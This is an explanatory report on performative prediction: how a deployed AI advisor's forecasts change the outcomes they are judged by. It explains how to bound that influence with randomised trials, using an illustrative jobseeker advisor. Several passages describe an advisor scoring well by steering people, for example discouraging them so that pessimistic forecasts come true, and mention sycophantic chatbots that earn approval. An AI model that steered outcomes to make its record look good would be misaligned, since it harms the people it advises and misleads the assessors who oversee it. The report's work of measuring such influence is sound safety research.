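# Measuring and bounding how much deployed AI advisors change the outcomes they are judged by

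## How advice changes the outcomes used to judge it

An AI advisor is a deployed system whose forecasts or recommendations people may act on. Examples include a bank's model that scores loan applicants, a hospital's model that estimates which patients will return after discharge, and a navigation service that picks the fastest road. When people act on a forecast, they can change the event it was about. Researchers call this effect of a prediction on its own target *performativity*. An advisor's *performative influence* is the causal effect that showing its prediction or advice has on the outcome, whether helpful or harmful.

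Performative influence complicates the usual way of judging a forecaster, which is to check whether the forecasts come true. Suppose an employment service gives its jobseekers an AI advisor. (The service and all figures about it are invented.) The advisor forecasts whether a jobseeker will be in work six months after taking a given course, and recommends courses based on these forecasts. All the courses end in the same month. Six months later, the service checks payroll records for every jobseeker, including those who took no course, and counts anyone with a current employer as in work. The advisor's hit rate is the share of its forecasts that match these records.

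Payroll records are among the most reliable outcome data because they don't depend on jobseekers' own reports. But jobseekers know the forecast for months before it is checked against those records. One who reads that her prospects are good may apply for more jobs, while one who reads that they are poor may give up or get extra coaching from a counsellor. The hit rate therefore reflects both how well the advisor predicted outcomes and how much its forecasts changed them.

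### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and within two days the withdrawals ruin it. The initially false rumour became true because people acted on it. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He also saw that such an episode corrupts the evidence, because whoever made the prediction can point to the bank's collapse and claim to have been right all along.

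People acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe drivers leaving a concert who all use the same navigation system. The system predicts that a small cross-country road will be the fastest way home. Many drivers take that road and it jams, so the prediction turns out wrong.

If a discouraging forecast makes a jobseeker stop applying, the employment service will count the forecast as correct. If the same forecast prompts a counsellor to arrange interview practice and the person finds a job, the service will count it as wrong, although the person is better off. Neither effect occurs unless somebody relies on the forecast. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* makes this a formal condition, requiring that people find a prediction credible and use it. A physician can use a prognosis to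 choose a treatment without telling the family, and a counsellor can act on a forecast that the jobseeker never reads.

### From economics to machine learning

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928, before Merton named the problem, that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast published with enough authority would alter the activity it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. All three concluded that a public forecast can influence events and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, restate the argument with a response function, y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the published forecast and y the outcome that follows. If both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies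 ŷ = R(ŷ) and so comes true.

Suppose the employment service's advisor publishes a single forecast, ŷ, for a group of similar jobseekers, and the share who find work is given by the response function R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. If the advisor published nothing, 45% would find work. Publishing that figure would make it wrong, because the forecast would raise the share to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 52.5%. If the advisor published 60% instead, exactly 60% would find work. Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that events may confirm a "false" prediction and falsify a "correct" one. He also doubts that forecasters could make practical use of the 1954 result, since they would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe them.

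Machine learning researchers assumed that a model's predictions did not affect the source of its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In its opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

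They also studied the usual remedy for drifting data, which is to retrain the model on whatever comes in. Under certain conditions on the error measure, and if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model, repeated retraining settles on a *performatively stable* model, meaning one that looks optimal on the data its own deployment produces. Likewise, if the illustrative advisor started at 45% and kept replacing its forecast with the latest observed share, the forecast would move to 52.5%, then 56.25%, then about 58.1%, and on towards 60%. Publishing the forecasts accounts for 15 of the final 60 percentage points, even though each step looks like the correction of an error.

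### Changed outcomes and changed people

Kehrenberg and colleagues use the bank example again to distinguish two ways a model can alter the data. The higher interest rate makes default more likely, which changes the outcome itself. Customers may also rearrange their finances to look creditworthy, which changes how they present themselves to the bank. Jobseekers could likewise pad their profiles with skills they think the advisor favours.

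The advisor could also change who uses the service. If people with discouraging forecasts leave, next year's jobseekers will have more encouraging forecasts on average. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a "sampling feedback loop" of this sort, in which some populations shrink in successive rounds of training data and can disappear.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) focuses on how a prediction changes outcomes by determining an intervention that influences what happens to the person. Performative influence, as defined above, is this kind of change, but the other kinds can be mistaken for it. If more jobseekers are in work after the advisor is introduced, the same people may be doing better, or the service may be counting different people.

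### Learning and steering

Because the data depend on the model, a forecaster has two ways to score well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by splitting up a model's expected error, or risk. Let φ be the model that shaped the current data and θ a new model. Then the risk of θ after deployment is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + ( Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ).

The first term is the new model's error on the world as it stands, and reducing it is *learning*. The difference in parentheses is the change in error from moving people to different outcomes. Reducing error this way is *steering*, which need not be intentional or harmful.

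The illustrative advisor shows how much steering can contribute. Under squared error, a forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0.16 for each person who finds work and 0.36 for each who does not. When the advisor publishes 60% and 60% find work, the average error is 0.24. If it instead tells the whole group that they are certain to find work, 80% do, according to the response function, and the average error falls to 0.20. On the earlier outcomes, with 60% in work, the same forecast would have had an error of 0.40. It is therefore a much worse forecast in terms of learning, but steering more than makes up the difference by raising the share who find work.

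The score is indifferent to which way people move. Take a second illustrative group with worse prospects, whose response function is 0.2 + 0.5ŷ. The self-consistent forecast is now 40%, again with an error of 0.24. The lowest error the advisor can reach is again 0.20, and it gets there by telling everybody that they have no chance of work, after which only 20% find any. A developer who tried several versions of the advisor and kept the best scorer would choose this one, without anybody having meant harm. (How far an operator *could* move people by changing the outputs is a separate quantity, performative power.)

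### What would have happened anyway

To distinguish an advisor's foresight from its influence, we have to compare a person's outcome with what it would have been without the advice. Statisticians express this with two *potential outcomes*. For a given jobseeker, Y(1) is whether she is in work at the payroll check if she sees the advice, and Y(0) is whether she is in work if she does not. The advice changed her outcome if the two differ. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) likewise treats deploying a model as an intervention, with the prediction as a direct cause of the outcome. Each jobseeker either sees the advice or does not, so the payroll records contain only one of her two potential outcomes.

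Consider 1,000 jobseekers who all saw the forecast "will be in work". The table gives two illustrative accounts of them.

| Illustrative figures | Foresight only | Foresight and influence |
|---|---|---|
| In work with or without the advice | 800 | 500 |
| In work only with the advice | 0 | 300 |
| Out of work with or without the advice | 200 | 200 |
| In work at the payroll check, having seen the advice | 800 | 800 |
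| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| Would have been in work had the service withheld the advice | 800 | 500 |

The service can observe the fourth and fifth rows, which are the same in both accounts, but not the last row. More data of the same kind, even from a million jobseekers, would make the estimate of the 80% very precise but would not fill in the last row.

In the second account the influence did some good, since 300 people have jobs because of it. But suppose instead that 1,000 people read "will not be in work" and 800 are out of work at the payroll check. The hit rate is again 80%, whether the advisor correctly identified 800 people who would not have found work anyway or discouraged 300 of them from taking jobs they would otherwise have found. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version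 of this result for medicine. It shows that doctors who base treatment decisions on a prediction model can harm a group of patients while the model keeps good discrimination, the ability to distinguish patients who will have the outcome from those who will not.

An advisor's helpful influence can make its forecasts look wrong. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted and offer those patients preventive follow-up. When the follow-up prevents a readmission, the high-risk forecast looks like a false alarm.

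Stricter tests than the hit rate have the same problem. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the outcome occurs for 70% of the people who receive a forecast of 70%, and *multicalibrated* if this also holds within many subgroups. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that pass such tests no matter how strongly the forecasts influence outcomes. Someone looking only at the resulting data might conclude that the forecasts had no influence and that the system was "just a great predictor". Perdomo also constructs a case in which a predictor passes every test of this kind but explains none of the variation in outcomes.

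Assessors can learn something about an advisor's influence from its calibration if they also have data from before deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has left the distribution of outcomes unchanged, and they therefore call such a model useless for decision making. In the first illustrative group, the calibrated forecast was 45% before the advisor published anything and 60% afterwards, and the advisor's influence caused the difference. In a real job market, though, a wave of hiring could cause the same difference.

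### Outcome records in a safety case

These difficulties matter when someone has to decide whether an advisor is safe to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that a growing body of work proposes applying such methods to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, so a developer has to show more than that the design follows a standard or that the testing used the best available techniques.

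Payroll records seem to meet that demand, and they are most tempting when assessors cannot check the advice itself. An assessor who reads "take the logistics course" has no correct answer to compare it with. The advisor may draw on more vacancies and career histories than any counsellor could read, so a recommendation that looks odd might be a mistake, or it might reflect something a counsellor would have missed, which is the reason for using the advisor. Outcome records appear to let the assessor skip that question, because they show that the people who followed the recommendation were in work six months later, as the advisor forecast.

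But this argument is circular. The assessor trusts the advisor because its forecasts come true, and they come true partly because jobseekers trust the advisor. Approval makes the problem worse, because a safety case gives the advisor more credibility and leads more people to act on its advice. Where its forecasts are self-fulfilling, later payroll records will then match them even more closely. A harmful advisor could therefore have the same record as a far-sighted one. To tell them apart, the assessor needs evidence about Y(0), the outcomes people would have had without the advice. The most direct source is a trial that withholds advice at random. Even a good trial cannot show that the influence is exactly zero, so the assessor must also state how large it could still be.

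## Choosing the outcome, the comparison and the measure of influence

A *bound* is an upper limit on an advisor's influence, stated with its confidence level, population, outcome and time span. One advisor can have many correct bounds, because a limit such as "at most five percentage points" depends on which outcome the assessor records, what they compare the advice with, and how they combine many people's changes into one number. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the data can often find a combination that makes the advisor look safe, so the assessor should write the choices down before the first jobseeker sees any advice.

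### Outcomes the advisor cannot touch

The illustrative job-search advisor can change a payroll record only by changing whether somebody has a job, which is the influence the assessor wants to measure. But it can change a satisfaction score either by improving a jobseeker's situation or by changing only how she judges it. If the advisor has persuaded her that the logistics course was the right choice, she will probably rate it highly even if it did nothing for her.

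Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this in users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used an automated classifier to flag conversations with *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a user would form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, the flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average where the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average where it showed that a user had acted against their values, which users often said they regretted. So ratings fell where users had noticed a problem, and it is hard to notice that a belief is false while you hold it. The comparison is observational, so we don't know how the same users would have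 rated a different answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a user's approval as independent evidence that the advice was sound.

People's reports of their own behaviour have a related weakness. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted with the model about their hobbies. The personal advice therefore added about 16 percentage points, far less than the 75.6% figure suggests on its own. Even that difference depends on what people remember and how they like to describe themselves. For the job-search advisor, enrolment records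 would show who took the recommended course.

The assessor should also not let the advisor, or a closely related model, grade the outcome. In the UK trial, GPT-4o was the advisor and also checked whether the conversations stayed on their assigned topics. That is a reasonable way to check the set-up, but it would be a poor way to decide whether GPT-4o's advice had worked.

An outcome can be outside the advisor's control and still miss the influence that matters. "In work at six months" does not measure pay, hours or occupation, so an advisor could move hundreds of people from office jobs to warehouse jobs without changing the figure. If course providers pay the employment service for each enrolment, the assessor should record which providers people enrol with, because the operator has a motive to steer people to those that pay. The choice of people to study also matters because, as Kallus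 (2022) points out in *What's the Harm?*, results describe the population in the study, which may leave out some of the groups who will later use the system.

### Compared with what?

Y(0) is a jobseeker's outcome without the advice, but this definition doesn't specify what she does instead. She might do nothing, search the web, see a human counsellor or ask another chatbot, and Y(0) has a different value for each.

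Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect, and so whether it is harmful, depends on what it replaces. He starts with a study in *Science* that concluded that flattering chatbots are harmful. Participants discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot, and those who got the flattering one came away more certain that they were right and less inclined to apologise. In one experiment, though, the researchers had instructed the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified. Without a chatbot, few people with a grievance would seek out such a critic, and they would be more likely to talk to a spouse or friend, who might flatter them more than either chatbot. Tappin accepts that the study measured the effect of more flattery against less, but he objects to reading it as a measure of what flattering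 chatbots do to people who would otherwise have done something else.

Other research he reviews shows the same pattern. In one experiment, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting with one's thoughts did not. People who explored a factual topic with a chatbot knew more afterwards than people who looked nothing up, but no more than people who searched the web. Chatbots sometimes did better than material written by experts and sometimes worse.

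In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who received personal advice from a chatbot showed no lasting difference in well-being from people who chatted with one about hobbies. Because both groups used a chatbot, the trial cannot show how either would have fared without one. A new model can also look better or worse depending on whether it is compared with people or with an older model. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from AI models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, but preferred GPT-4o to its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

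The next table applies this to the job-search advisor. The *average effect* is the mean outcome when the advice is shown minus the mean outcome when it is withheld. Here, each mean is the share of people in work.

| What jobseekers use instead (illustrative) | In work with that alternative | In work with the advisor | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 60% | +15 points |
| A web search | 52% | 60% | +8 points |
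| A human counsellor | 63% | 60% | −3 points |
| A rival chatbot | 59% | 60% | +1 point |
| Last year's version of the advisor | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The advisor behaves identically in every row, yet a supporter could accurately quote the first row and a critic the third. The last two rows are the most dangerous in a safety case, because a small difference between similar systems can hide a large influence they share. The rival chatbot also raises employment by 14 points compared with nothing. Comparing each new version only with the previous one lets influence build up in the same way. Five updates that each add three points would all pass a three-point limit, but together they would move the outcome by 15 points.

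Tappin argues that the right comparison depends on the question. To find out what chatbots do to individuals and society, he would compare using them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. A trial can measure this effect directly by withholding the advice from some participants and leaving them free to look for help elsewhere. The result holds only while the mix of alternatives stays the same, and Tappin notes that widespread adoption changes those alternatives, since the friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

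The choice of comparison also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people into "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its global turnover, but Tappin found no baseline for "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines.

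To decide whether to switch the advisor on, the employment service should compare it with whatever people would otherwise do. If most of those people would turn to similar chatbots, that comparison is not enough to bound the advisor's influence. The safety case should then also state the effect compared with having no AI advice, even though that comparison will become harder to arrange as chatbots spread.

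### Average effects and changed distributions

Let p₁ be the share of jobseekers who would be in work if everyone saw the advice, and p₀ the share if nobody did. A trial estimates p₁ from the *advised arm* and p₀ from the *withheld arm*, the randomly formed groups that do and do not see the advice. The average effect is p₁ − p₀. (These definitions assume that one person's advice does not affect another person's outcome. Where jobseekers compete for the same vacancies, that assumption can fail.)

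The average effect is easy to estimate and explain, but it measures only the net gain or loss on a single scale. For example, an AI advisor might change what work people do without changing the employment rate.

| Position at six months (illustrative) | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Out of work | 40% | 40% |
| Logistics | 10% | 30% |
| Care work | 20% | 12% |
| Office work | 30% | 18% |

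The *total variation distance* between the two columns picks this up. If P₁(y) and P₀(y) are the shares of people with outcome y when the advice is shown and withheld, then

TV = ½ Σ |P₁(y) − P₀(y)|,

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Here the differences are 0, 20, 8 and 12 points, which add up to 40, so the distance is 20 points. At least a fifth of jobseekers must therefore be in a different position because of the advice, since no smaller number of moves could turn one column into the other. The sum counts each net move twice, once where people leave and once where they arrive, and the factor of one half corrects for that. With a yes/no outcome, the total variation distance is simply |p₁ − p₀|.

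Total variation counts all changes in outcome equally, whatever their size. If the outcome were annual pay, a rise of 1% would count as much as losing the whole salary. When the size of a change matters, the assessor can use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change in people's outcomes that would turn one distribution into the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it to define how sensitive a population's data are to changes in a model.

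*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes giving people randomly drawn predictions and comparing the resulting outcomes with a standard test for a difference between distributions, such as chi-squared or Fisher's exact test. A clear difference shows that the predictions affect outcomes, but not by how much. If the test finds no clear difference, the study might only have been too small, so bounding the influence requires a confidence interval around its estimate.

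### The share of people changed

Both measures compare whole groups. Suppose the advice helps one jobseeker find work and discourages another who would otherwise have found it. The number in work is the same as it would have been without the advice, although the advice changed both people's outcomes. The *share of people changed* is the fraction whose outcome would differ with and without the advice, so it counts both of them.

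No trial can observe this share directly, since it depends on both of each person's potential outcomes, but the two employment rates limit what it can be. Divide jobseekers into four groups and write a, b, c and d for their shares of the total:

| | In work without the advice | Out of work without the advice |
|---|---|---|
| In work with the advice | a | b |
| Out of work with the advice | c | d |

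The advice changed the outcomes of the people in b, whom it helped into work, and in c, whom it kept out of work. The rates give a + b = p₁ and a + c = p₀, and the four shares add up to 1. So b = p₁ − a and c = p₀ − a, and

share changed = b + c = p₁ + p₀ − 2a.

Only a, the share in work either way, is unknown. Since b and c cannot be negative, a cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₀. Setting a to that value gives the lowest possible share changed, |p₁ − p₀|.

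For the highest, a must be as small as possible. It cannot be below zero, and it cannot be below p₁ + p₀ − 1 either, because d = 1 − p₁ − p₀ + a would then be negative. If the two rates add up to 1 or less, a can be zero and the share changed is p₁ + p₀. If they add up to more than 1, the smallest a is p₁ + p₀ − 1 and the share changed is 2 − p₁ − p₀. Therefore

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ share changed ≤ min(p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀).

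Every value of a between its two extremes gives a possible set of four shares with the correct totals, so the rates alone cannot narrow the range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains that the shares cannot be determined exactly because the same three equations have four unknowns. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) likewise proves that the corresponding limits on individual effects are the tightest possible when the outcome is yes or no.

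If half of the jobseekers find work in each arm, the average effect is zero, but the share whose outcomes the advice changed could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The advice may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have led everyone who would otherwise have been without work to find it and prevented everyone else from finding it. Kallus gives the same example for an online experiment in which half of users click on either version of a page, and concludes that a change with no average effect cannot seriously be called harmless. With the illustrative rates of 60% and 45%, the share changed could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. A larger trial would estimate the two rates more precisely but leave this range almost as wide.

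Wu and colleagues observe that the true share can be at the top of the range only if nobody would be in work both with and without the advice, or if nobody would be out of work in both cases, and either situation would be strange. The range is also much narrower for rare outcomes. If 2% of people lose their home with the advice and 1% without it, the advice must change the outcome for between 1% and 3% of people.

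For common outcomes, the assessor can narrow the range with *covariates*, which are facts recorded about each person before the advice, such as work history. The assessor works out the range separately for each group of people with similar covariates, then averages the results. In the following example, each group makes up half of all jobseekers.

| Illustrative group | In work, advice withheld | In work, advice shown | Share changed | Share kept out of work by the advice |
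|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work experience | 90% | 80% | 10–30% | 10–20% |
| No recent experience | 10% | 20% | 10–30% | 0–10% |
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 50% | 50% | 0–100% | 0–50% |
| Everyone, averaging the two groups | 50% | 50% | 10–30% | 5–15% |

The range shrinks because work history predicts employment well. When 90% of a group would find work without the advice, the advice can help at most 10% of them find it. Because the employment rate is also high with the advice, the advice can't have prevented many people from finding work. The lower limit also rises, because the advice had opposite effects in the two groups, and these offset each other in the overall average.

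Kallus applied this method to an experiment with French jobseekers, who received standard benefits, access to public counselling or access to private counselling. The outcome was re-employment within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, and without covariates the data were consistent with no one being harmed. With covariates, the minimum share harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) reports a larger shift in a study of microcredit in Egypt, where covariates raised the estimated minimum share of households harmed from 0.9% to 26%. Covariates do not always lower the maximum much. In Bosnia, the same paper's estimates of the share harmed ran from 10.8% to 94.6% of households, even with covariates.

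An assumption can also narrow the range. Wu and colleagues suggest assuming that a person's two potential outcomes are positively correlated, so that people who would do well without the treatment also tend to do well with it. The share harmed is then at most p₀(1 − p₁). If both rates are 50%, at most 25% of people are harmed and at most 50% have their outcome changed. Wu and colleagues consider the assumption mild in medicine, where a patient's general health affects both outcomes. The assumption is riskier for an advisor that chooses whom to encourage. If the advisor steered interviews away from strong candidates and towards weak ones, the correlation could be negative, and an ordinary trial would not reveal it.

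Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Reach of Treatment Effects*, use covariates to find how large a group the treatment could have left entirely unaffected. If that group can only be small, the treatment's effects must extend to many kinds of people. Their method could therefore show that an advisor's influence is widespread, but not that it is confined to a few people.

### Performative power

All of these measures describe the advice that people actually received. An operator can change that advice overnight, by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of what the operator could do. *Performative power* is the largest average change in people's outcomes that the operator could cause by changing the system's outputs:

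P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of people, and the sum runs over every person u in it. F is the set of changes the operator could make, z(u) is a person's outcome as things stand, and z_f(u) is what it would be after change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two outcomes are, and E averages over chance. (Where F has no single largest element, the maximum becomes the smallest number that no change can exceed.)

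For a yes/no outcome, dist can be 1 if the person's outcome changes and 0 otherwise. Performative power is then the largest share of people whose outcomes a single available change could alter. Gains and losses both count as changes, so they don't cancel out.

In the last section's first illustrative group, 60% found work under the published forecast. Telling everyone they had no chance would have cut the share to 30%. The operator could therefore change the outcomes of at least 30% of the group, twice the 15-point average effect of the current forecast compared with no advice. The effect of any single change in output is a lower limit on performative power. An upper limit is much harder to establish, because it has to cover every output in F, including ones nobody has tried. It also depends on what the assessor puts in F, because the operator can do more by choosing a message for each person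 than by choosing one for everybody.

The definition is practical for safety work because the assessor does not need to know what the operator wants or whether the operator is succeeding. It also bears on the choice of comparison. Hardt and colleagues analyse a model in which people change their own features to win a favourable decision from a firm, and the firm's power is at most proportional to how much better its service is than the alternatives. Competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce that power to zero. But the users in this model know what the firm is rewarding and choose rationally among their options, whereas a jobseeker who does not realise that an advisor is steering her has no reason to switch. In another of their models, firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Chatbots that give much the same advice might have a similar combined effect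 without any agreement between their makers.

### Wanted and harmful influence

People consult an advisor because they want it to influence the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish two views of such influence among researchers on performativity. The "appraisal" view treats it as potentially positive, while the "mitigation" view calls for counteracting it. Anyone making a safety case has to decide whether to bound all influence or only the harmful part.

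"Harmful" can refer to how the advisor influences someone or to what happens to her afterwards. Sharma and colleagues' definition is closer to the first: an interaction disempowers a person to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Neither changed behaviour nor deference counts by itself. A jobseeker who lets the advisor choose her course because it has better information about vacancies has not been disempowered if she understands her situation and the choice fits what she wants. Tappin similarly distinguishes the size of persuasion from its quality, and argues that a chatbot which changed people's votes with accurate information and reasonable arguments would not obviously be harmful.

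Advice can fail in one of these two senses without failing in the other. Flattery may push someone into a course that gets her a good job, while honest and careful advice may lead to a job that disappears a month later. Payroll records can reveal only the second failure. To find the first, the assessor has to examine the conversations, and the tools for this are still rough. Sharma and colleagues estimate that severe distortion of beliefs was a risk in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they warn that their classifiers make mistakes and that a single transcript often does not show what the user did next.

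One reason to limit all influence is that doing so doesn't require anyone to judge which changes were good. A developer under pressure to release a product is badly placed to judge this. Users' approval of conversations that left them with false beliefs suggests that they cannot always judge it either. A limit on all influence also covers harms that nobody thought to look for, provided that they show up in the recorded outcome. If the advice changed that outcome for at most 4% of people, it cannot have made it worse for more than 4%.

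A good advisor would fail this test. If the illustrative service limited all influence to five percentage points, it would have to reject an advisor that raised employment from 45% to 60%, and the developer's easiest way to pass would be to make the advice less useful. A 20-point limit would accept this advisor, but also one that lowered employment by 20 points. A limit on harm avoids this problem, but the average effect isn't enough to check it. Wu and colleagues describe two groups of patients for whom a drug has the same average benefit of 60 points. In one group, the drug helps 80% of patients and harms 20%, while in the other it helps 60% and harms nobody.

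Whether to bound only harmful influence or all influence depends on whether the advice is supposed to change the outcome. Jobseekers consult the advisor to find work, so for employment the service should bound the share of people whom the advice keeps out of work, using covariates to make the bound as tight as possible. They did not ask the advisor to favour particular course providers or influence how they vote. For such outcomes, bounding all influence is safer, because a good advisor does not need to change them much and the service would otherwise have to decide what its users should choose.

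## Running a trial in which advice is withheld at random

The employment service can learn what jobseekers would do without the advice by withholding it from some of them. It has to choose them at random, because counsellors might withhold the advice from people who seemed likely to manage alone, and the keenest jobseekers might all opt in if given the choice. Random selection makes the advised and withheld arms alike on average in everything except the advice, even in things nobody recorded, such as motivation. The employment rate in the withheld arm then estimates what the rate in the advised arm would have been without the advice.

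### The steps and their order

In the illustrative service, the trial would run as follows.

1. The advisor generates a forecast and a course recommendation for every eligible jobseeker, and the service logs them with the time and the model version.
2. A program with no access to the advice assigns each jobseeker to an arm at random, with a probability that the assessor fixed beforehand.
3. The service shows the advice in the advised arm. In the withheld arm it hides the advice from jobseekers and counsellors alike.
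4. Six months later, someone who doesn't know the assignments looks up both arms in the payroll records, using the same rules for each.
5. The assessor compares the arms as assigned, so a jobseeker in the advised arm counts as advised even if she never opened the message.

If the service logs a forecast for every jobseeker before drawing lots, it can compare people with encouraging forecasts across the two arms, and nothing that happens after the draw can alter those forecasts. Drawing lots first and generating advice only for the people who will see it would cost less, but the service wouldn't know which members of the withheld arm would have had encouraging forecasts, so it could compare only the two arms as a whole. Filling in the missing forecasts later doesn't solve this, because by then the developer may have updated the model and the jobseekers may have changed their profiles. An advisor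 with access to the assignments might also forecast differently for the two arms.

Step 3 includes counsellors because a counsellor who has read a forecast can act on it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement in medicine. Doctors receive a computed risk score for most patients but not for those in a *hold-out set*, who can still receive any treatment available to the others.

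In step 5, comparing people who followed the advice with those who did not can mislead, because random assignment makes only the arms comparable. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, participants who reported following the advice had gained 0.11 more on a combined well-being score, two to three weeks after the conversation, than those who had not. But in the control group, participants who followed the chatbot's advice about their hobbies had gained 0.17 more than those who had not. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better.

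### Ghost ads

Advertisers log unshown messages for the same reason. Advertising software targets likely buyers, so a shoe company cannot tell from its sales how many customers its ads won over. It can bar a random control group from seeing the ad, but many people in both groups would never have seen it anyway, and including them adds noise. To compare only people who would have seen the ad, experimenters used to show the control group a charity's ad in its place. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, explain why this fails on platforms that learn from clicks. The software learns to show the shoe ad to people who like fashion and an ad about rescuing sea turtles to people who like nature, and those two audiences buy different numbers of shoes whichever ad they see.

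Their solution is to show control users whatever ad would have appeared without the shoe company, and to log a *ghost ad* each time the shoe ad would have appeared. In the version they ran on Google's display network, the platform first simulates an auction that includes the shoe ad and records whether that ad wins. It does this for users in both groups, then runs the real auction, leaving the shoe ad out for control users. Because the simulation works the same way in both groups, the users it picks out in each group are comparable. With this method, they found that ads shown to people who had already visited an online sports retailer's product pages raised purchases by about 11%.

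Johnson and colleagues warn against comparing treated users who saw the ad with control users whom the simulation predicted would see it. If the simulation overpredicts by 10%, the comparison is between 1,000 treated users and 1,100 control users, and the extra 100 may differ from the rest. The employment service should likewise compare everyone with a given logged forecast, including jobseekers in the advised arm who never read theirs.

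Ghost ads match real ads exactly only up to the first ad. After that, a user who clicks may get more ads, and nobody can know which control users would have clicked. Similarly, once a jobseeker has read an advisor's first recommendation and replied, the rest of her conversation has no counterpart in the withheld arm. The trial still measures the effect of the whole conversation, but the assessor can group people only by the advice logged at the start.

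### Separating foresight from influence

Suppose the advisor forecast that each of 2,000 jobseekers would find work, and the employment service randomly chose 1,000 of them to see their forecast and logged the other 1,000 forecasts without showing them. (These figures, like all the others for the service, are illustrative.) Six months later, 62% of those who saw their forecast are in work, compared with 54% of those who did not. Without a trial, the service would have reported a hit rate of 62%. The unshown forecasts could not influence anyone, so 8 points of that apparent accuracy come from showing the forecast.

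The 95% confidence interval for this difference is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/1000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1000) = 0.08 ± 0.043,

or roughly 4 to 12 points. An assessor who wants an upper limit should therefore start from 12 points and not from 8.

The log also lets the assessor examine discouraging forecasts separately. In this table, half of all jobseekers received each kind of forecast.

| Illustrative figures | Forecast shown | Forecast logged but unshown | Difference |
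|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "will be in work": share in work | 62% | 54% | +8 points |
| Forecast "will not be in work": share out of work | 70% | 65% | +5 points |
| Hit rate for both forecasts together | 66% | 59.5% | +6.5 points |
| Employment rate for everyone | 46% | 44.5% | +1.5 points |

Both kinds of forecast looked more accurate when people were shown them, but the 5 points in the second row represent people who would have had jobs if they hadn't been shown a discouraging forecast. This loss is almost invisible in the last row because the gains in the other group offset it, and a trial that didn't log the advice would have produced only that row.

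The service can also use the same log to measure how far the advisor steers people towards the courses it recommends. If 40% of the advised arm enrol in the course recommended to them, and 15% of the withheld arm enrol in the course the advisor chose for them but did not show them, then showing the recommendation raised enrolment in the recommended course by 25 percentage points. Without the 15% figure, the service might credit the advisor with all 40%.

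### Randomising people, decisions or a standing holdout

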